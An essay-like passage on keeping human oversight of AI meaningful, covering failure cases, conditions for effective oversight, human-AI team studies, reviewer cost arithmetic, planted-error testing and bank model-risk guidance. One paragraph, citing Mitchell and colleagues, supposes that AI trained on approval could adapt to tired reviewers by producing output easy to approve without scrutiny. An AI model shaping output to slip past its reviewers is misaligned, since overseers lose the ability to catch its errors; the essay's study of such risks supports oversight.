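| Case | What was missing | Who noticed, and when | Recovery | Who bore the cost |
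|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accounting firm | Skill at fixed-asset accounting | Accountants, clients or the tax agency (accounts differ), some months to a year after the firm dropped its program | About two years | Clients with wrong accounts, and the firm |
| Air France 447 | Training in flying by hand at high altitude | Investigators, after the crash | None possible | The 228 people on board |
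| Polish colonoscopy centres | Possibly attention, when the AI was off | Researchers who compared records from before and after | Unknown | Patients whose growths doctors may have missed |
| The Pentagon | A replacement for Claude | Its leaders, over a year after Claude reached classified networks | About seven months | The department and its contractors |
| Cigna | Time for doctors to read claims | Reporters, after years of refusals | Lawsuits continue | Patients with refused claims |

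No routine internal check revealed any of these problems. The accounting firm's reports, Air France's procedures and Cigna's scorecards did not show whether people could catch a mistake. Much of the harm fell on clients, passengers and patients, which gave the organisations less reason to pay for prevention.

The cases differ most in how quickly people learned of a mistake. A pilot who pulls the nose up too far gets a stall warning within a minute. The accountants' errors took months to surface. A Cigna doctor would hear about a wrong refusal only if the patient appealed, which few were expected to do. A doctor who misses a growth may never find out.

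The cases also differ in whether anyone had to practise. Regulators required it only of the pilots, and even their training left out the situation that killed them. The Polish doctors performed colonoscopies all the time, so if AI did make them worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. Cigna's doctors needed more time, so simulator sessions like the airlines' would not have helped their patients.

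### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
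- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. A job so dull that anyone's mind would wander fails this condition.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

Cigna's medical directors had causal power, since they could have declined to sign. But they lacked epistemic access because they had not read the files, and their monthly scorecard rewarded them for skipping this step. The pilots of Air France 447 had working controls and every reason to save the aircraft, but did not understand that it was stalling.

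Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a company that prevents a reviewer from understanding what she approves cannot pass the moral blame to her by having her sign off. They warn that legal responsibility may work differently.

Two reviewers could both meet these conditions, yet one might catch twice as many errors as the other. The difference would show only if someone measured how many errors each one catches. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

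Companies can also undermine good reviewers by accident. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to write a report only when she overrides the AI may approve a recommendation she doubts because she can't explain her doubts well enough. A company could avoid this by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their approvals too. Sterz and colleagues also warn against giving one person conflicting roles, such as making hiring fair while filling each post with the candidate who looks best. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and adds that satisfying, motivating work may make fitting intentions more likely.

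Sterz and colleagues also discuss a more fundamental criticism by Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. Such a policy may therefore make a bad system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who reviews its decisions. Similarly, at Cigna, a doctor's signature made an automated refusal look like a medical opinion. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on human oversight. This objection is strong against untested oversight, but much weaker where an organisation has measured its reviewers' detection rate and found it good.

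Mitchell and colleagues argue that even good reviewers of AI agents may get worse with time, and that the AI could adapt to their weaknesses. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and the next version's output will be even easier to approve without thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

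They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works. This difference makes adapting harder, but not necessarily impossible. An employer can look for warning signs in its own records, such as reviewers who spend less and less time on each case while approving just as many, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs could also mean that the AI has improved, so the employer would need to test the reviewers to find out.

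### What people add to AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

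When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One of the experiments shows both patterns across two tasks, with the same design and an equally accurate AI for each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

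Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This fits the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, who were worse than their AI and often overruled it when it was right. If so, a reviewer who improves decisions today may make them worse once the AI is better at the task than she is.

In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis, this time of generative AI. They had AI agents find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

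In the newer analysis, results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is also how most executives use AI advice. But the newer finding is exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models studied were probably well behind current ones.

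These averages are a poor guide to whether a company should keep its reviewers, because they cover many kinds of performance, including speed and creative quality, and do not weight mistakes by their consequences. Companies often want human review mainly to prevent a few very expensive mistakes, and a reviewer who does that can be worth keeping even if she lowers average accuracy.

### Counting what a reviewer catches and overturns

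Suppose a company receives 200 AI recommendations a month about how much credit to give its customers, and 4% of them, or eight, are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong recommendations but also overturns 5% of the sound ones. In an average month, she catches 3.2 errors and overturns 9.6 sound recommendations.

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the company would be better off without her review. It would make eight wrong decisions a month by following the AI alone, but it makes 14.4 with her review, including the 4.8 AI errors she misses. Her review would help only if her false alarm rate were below 3.2 ÷ 192, or about 1.7%.

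The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Lending to a customer who is about to go bankrupt usually costs more than turning away a good one. She overturns three sound decisions for every error she catches, so, leaving aside her time, the review saves money if approving a bad recommendation costs more than three times as much as overturning a sound one.

At 15 minutes each, the reviewer's 200 monthly reviews take 50 hours, or almost 16 hours for each error she catches. If an hour costs $100, the reviews cost $5,000 a month. Suppose that approving a bad decision costs $10,000 and overturning a sound one costs $1,000. She then saves the company $32,000 by catching 3.2 errors and loses it $9,600 by overturning 9.6 sound decisions. After the $5,000 for her time, the company is $17,400 better off each month. If approving a bad decision costs only $3,000, the company loses $5,000 a month by employing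 her.

The reviewer becomes less useful as the AI improves, even if her own accuracy stays the same. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, she catches 0.8 errors a month and overturns 9.9 sound recommendations. Her review then does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 12 times as harmful as overturning a sound one.

The company could do better by letting her flag a recommendation without overturning it. She would flag about 13 a month, and roughly one in four would be a real error. If a colleague spent an hour on each and judged them all correctly, the company would still catch the 3.2 errors but no longer lose any sound decisions. This would take much less time than having two people review all 200.

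To make these calculations, a company needs to know how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how often she overturns sound advice. It can estimate the AI's error rate by having experts thoroughly re-examine a random sample of recommendations. To measure the reviewer's performance, it can give her cases with known answers.

### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners this way while they work. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom encounter. Software called threat image projection therefore adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of some passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether she has found a planted image. If she has, she inspects the X-ray again with the planted image removed.

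*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79% on average) than of the planted images, so the scores can overstate how well screeners detect real items.

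A company could similarly put mistakes into some of the AI's recommendations and correct them before anyone acts on the recommendations. If the credit reviewer caught 12 out of 30, her detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. That range is wide, but it can still be enough for some decisions. Even at 58%, she would catch only 4.6 errors a month and overturn 9.6 sound decisions, so if a missed error costs as much as an overturned sound decision, the company should still change how she works. If she caught 40 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 31% to 50%.

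The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the company would plant about six errors a month and take five months to reach 30. It should also include recommendations that experts have confirmed are sound, so that it can measure false alarms. The airport's system could not measure them, although some systems can by showing prepared images of harmless bags.

Comparing individual reviewers takes more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per person were enough for a rough comparison if the images were hard enough. They recommend higher reliability where a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took 214 images on average. A company with 200 recommendations a month could therefore learn something useful about a team within half a year, but it should not use the same results to decide individual bonuses.

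Reviewing 30 planted errors takes only 7.5 hours. It takes more effort for an expert to invent mistakes that look real, which is also difficult in airport security. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged about a third to be unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe. A screener could learn to look for odd images instead of weapons. Similarly, if a company's planted errors are all misplaced decimal points, its reviewers may become very good at finding those but miss an absurd assumption about growth.

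Familiarity with the images can also make the test useless. At the airport in Buser's study, screeners' scores rose over the four years, and the number of images needed for a rough comparison went from 93 to 189. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in the work of AI agents, but warn that people may start working for the score and that employers may use the data for surveillance. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is often sensible. A University of Basel thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, notes that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) described a study in which busy screeners' detection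 rates began to fall after ten minutes. If a reviewer does all her checking in one long afternoon, her results may reflect tiredness more than skill.

### Deciding first

Planted errors show whether a reviewer catches mistakes. A company can learn why she misses them by having her record her own answer before she sees the AI's. If her answers are usually wrong, she lacks skill or information. If they are usually right but she abandons them after seeing the AI's, the problem is automation bias.

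Deciding before consulting the AI may also improve the decision. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it. They cite research in which making people think through a case themselves partly countered this effect, although they also liked the system less. The evidence comes from experiments on specific tasks and does not show how large the benefit would be for managers.

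Deciding first is slow because the reviewer has to do the work herself. If each credit decision takes an hour without AI, deciding all 200 first would take 200 hours a month. A random sample of 20 would take 20 hours and still show whether her judgement was getting worse.

This becomes a formality if she writes "probably approve" every time or gets her answer from another AI system. Specific answers help, such as a credit limit in dollars and the fact that would change her mind. The company should also pick the cases at random and at short notice, so that she cannot save her effort for the ones she expects to count.

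### Working without AI

Regular work without AI directly tests whether people can still do the work themselves, and may help them keep that ability. The strongest evidence for this comes from outside management. In an experiment described earlier, people caught more of an automated system's failures after a short period of manual control. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that baggage screeners need recurrent training to keep their detection rates high. Airlines also have to test pilots regularly.

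The main drawback of a monthly day without AI is lost output, because the team gives up AI's help for about 5% of its working time. Managers learn little from the day unless somebody scores the work. They should choose a real task, time it, and compare the result with what the team produces using AI. The exercise becomes a formality when people pick easy tasks or the day turns into general training. One leader told BCG that training days were "no longer used to learn but to generate content with AI tools".

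### Explaining a decision unaided

A quicker test is to pick a decision a manager has approved and ask her to explain it without notes or AI. She should be able to say what it assumes, where the main figures came from and what would have changed her mind. This takes perhaps 20 minutes. A similar question exposed the problem at the Finnish accounting firm.

The test is good at finding people who do not understand what they have signed, but it does not measure how many errors they catch. A manager who speaks fluently can defend a bad decision, or may explain a good one badly because of nerves. The automation experiments on accountability had mixed results, so we also don't know how much people's work improves when they know they may have to explain it.

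If the questions are always the same, managers will have AI prepare the answers. The questioner therefore needs to know enough about the subject to ask follow-up questions the managers have not prepared for.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have used mathematical models for decades to set credit limits and estimate losses. In 2011 US regulators asked them to subject these models to "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, objective people with enough influence to get the model changed. These requirements are much like the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, except that the analysis is done by people other than the model's developers and users.

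The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April, replacing the 2011 guidance. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegAlert's summary, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance still emphasises "effective independent challenge".

The banking regulators' new model risk guidance explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore cover an older machine-learning model that scores borrowers, but not a language model that writes the credit committee's papers. The regulators planned to ask for information about generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the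 Era of AI* (2026).

The guidance is also not binding. The consultancy KPMG notes that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if the bank's poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A company outside banking can still use this idea, but it would have to pay skilled people who don't produce anything themselves, and protect them when they delay a project that a senior manager wants. Their challenge is nominal if their objections never change anything. The company can check by counting how many models or decisions it has altered, delayed or dropped because of those objections. A low count could also mean that the models were good, so the company should sometimes give the challengers a model with a known flaw to see whether they find it.

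### What companies are trying

BCG's study of senior leaders describes several practices that companies have adopted to protect people's skills. It gives no before-and-after measurements for any of them, so the evidence is mostly the companies' own accounts. The drawbacks and risks in the table are inferences from how each practice works.

| Practice | Evidence | Main cost | How it could become a ritual |
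|---|---|---|---|
| Shell has junior staff frame a problem and produce a basic analysis before they use AI | BCG reports better questions, clearer reasons and faster progress towards independent work | Slower work by junior staff | They write the "first" analysis with AI |
| Managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, assess whether staff can challenge AI output | BCG reports stronger accountability | Managers' time | Staff raise trivial objections to get good marks |
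| An Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month | No results reported | Staff time every month | Sessions have little to do with people's actual work |
| A US telecommunications company is introducing yearly three-day hackathons without AI | Too new | Three days a year | An enjoyable event that nobody learns from |
| Some organisations put invented facts and strange answers into training to see how staff respond | Research cited by Sterz and colleagues suggests that practice with a system's errors helps people spot them later | Preparing realistic errors | Staff learn the same few errors |
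| Some leaders want AI tools to ask for a person's reasoning before giving a recommendation | No results reported | A short delay each time | People type anything to get past the question |

Drills with deliberate AI errors have the best support because researchers have tested similar training. Shell's approach also fits the earlier experiments on learning with AI. The Indian bank's sessions include case studies, design exercises and industry briefings. The briefings may be useful without showing whether anyone could do their job if the AI failed.

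Employers also have to be careful about linking these practices to pay and promotion. Salesforce, a software company, found that introducing new evaluation methods alongside new technology made staff anxious and distorted their performance. It kept its usual evaluation schedule and rewarded people for sharing what they learned. An employer that starts planting errors should probably tell staff and use the first results to improve the process rather than to judge individuals.

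Checklists carry a similar risk. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) discusses the criticism that people who complete an ethics checklist may assume they have met the requirement behind it. Its response is to have groups debate which problems in a case are most serious. A manager can test any of these practices by asking what happened the last time somebody failed. If nobody ever has, or if failing changed nothing, the practice is probably nominal.

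### A chief executive's few large decisions

A chief executive who makes three acquisitions in ten years has too few to measure her detection rate. Even if all three succeed, the 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from about 44% to 100%. The success of an acquisition is also hard to judge, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that overreliance on AI is harder to detect where there is no clear standard for a correct answer.

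She can show that she has the knowledge, time, authority and incentive needed to oversee acquisitions, and that she catches errors in the parts of a decision that people can check. But nobody can show that her oversight is meaningful in the full sense, because that would require a measurable rate.

With so few decisions, she at least has time to examine each one thoroughly. She could not spend 40 hours on her own analysis of each of 200 credit decisions a month, but 40 hours is very little for a $500 million acquisition.

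It would suit her best to decide before she opens the AI's analysis. She could write a page giving the highest price she would pay, the assumptions that matter most and what would make her withdraw, and give it to the chairman. She could then read the analysis and record what she changed and why. This works only if some of her information comes from sources other than the AI. If she has learned about the target company entirely from AI summaries, her page will repeat their errors. She should read some of the main contracts herself and talk to a few customers.

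The board can then question her without papers and appoint somebody to argue against the purchase. That person needs separate sources of information and should not depend on her for promotion or on the deal for a fee. AI can also help find weaknesses. BCG describes lawyers and policy staff who have it work backwards from the worst outcome. A different model would be better for this than the one that wrote the recommendation, though the two may still make some of the same mistakes.

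The board could practise finding errors in the papers from an old deal, with the names changed and a serious error hidden in the accounts. Planting errors in the papers for a real acquisition would be dangerous, because a director might remember a false debt figure even after someone had corrected it. A few exercises would not produce a reliable detection rate, but directors who missed a misclassified debt would learn something about how they read.

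Her staff can also measure the AI's factual accuracy on the deal itself. Suppose its memorandum makes 200 factual claims, and they trace a random 30 back to the original documents. If three are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 26%, which is a good reason to check the other 170 before the board meets. Checking the facts would not establish whether the company is worth buying, because the growth forecast could be badly wrong even if every fact were right.

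If the acquisition fails years later, the board can compare her page of notes with the AI's recommendation and see which contained the assumption that turned out to be wrong. Without the notes, the board would have to rely on what people remembered.
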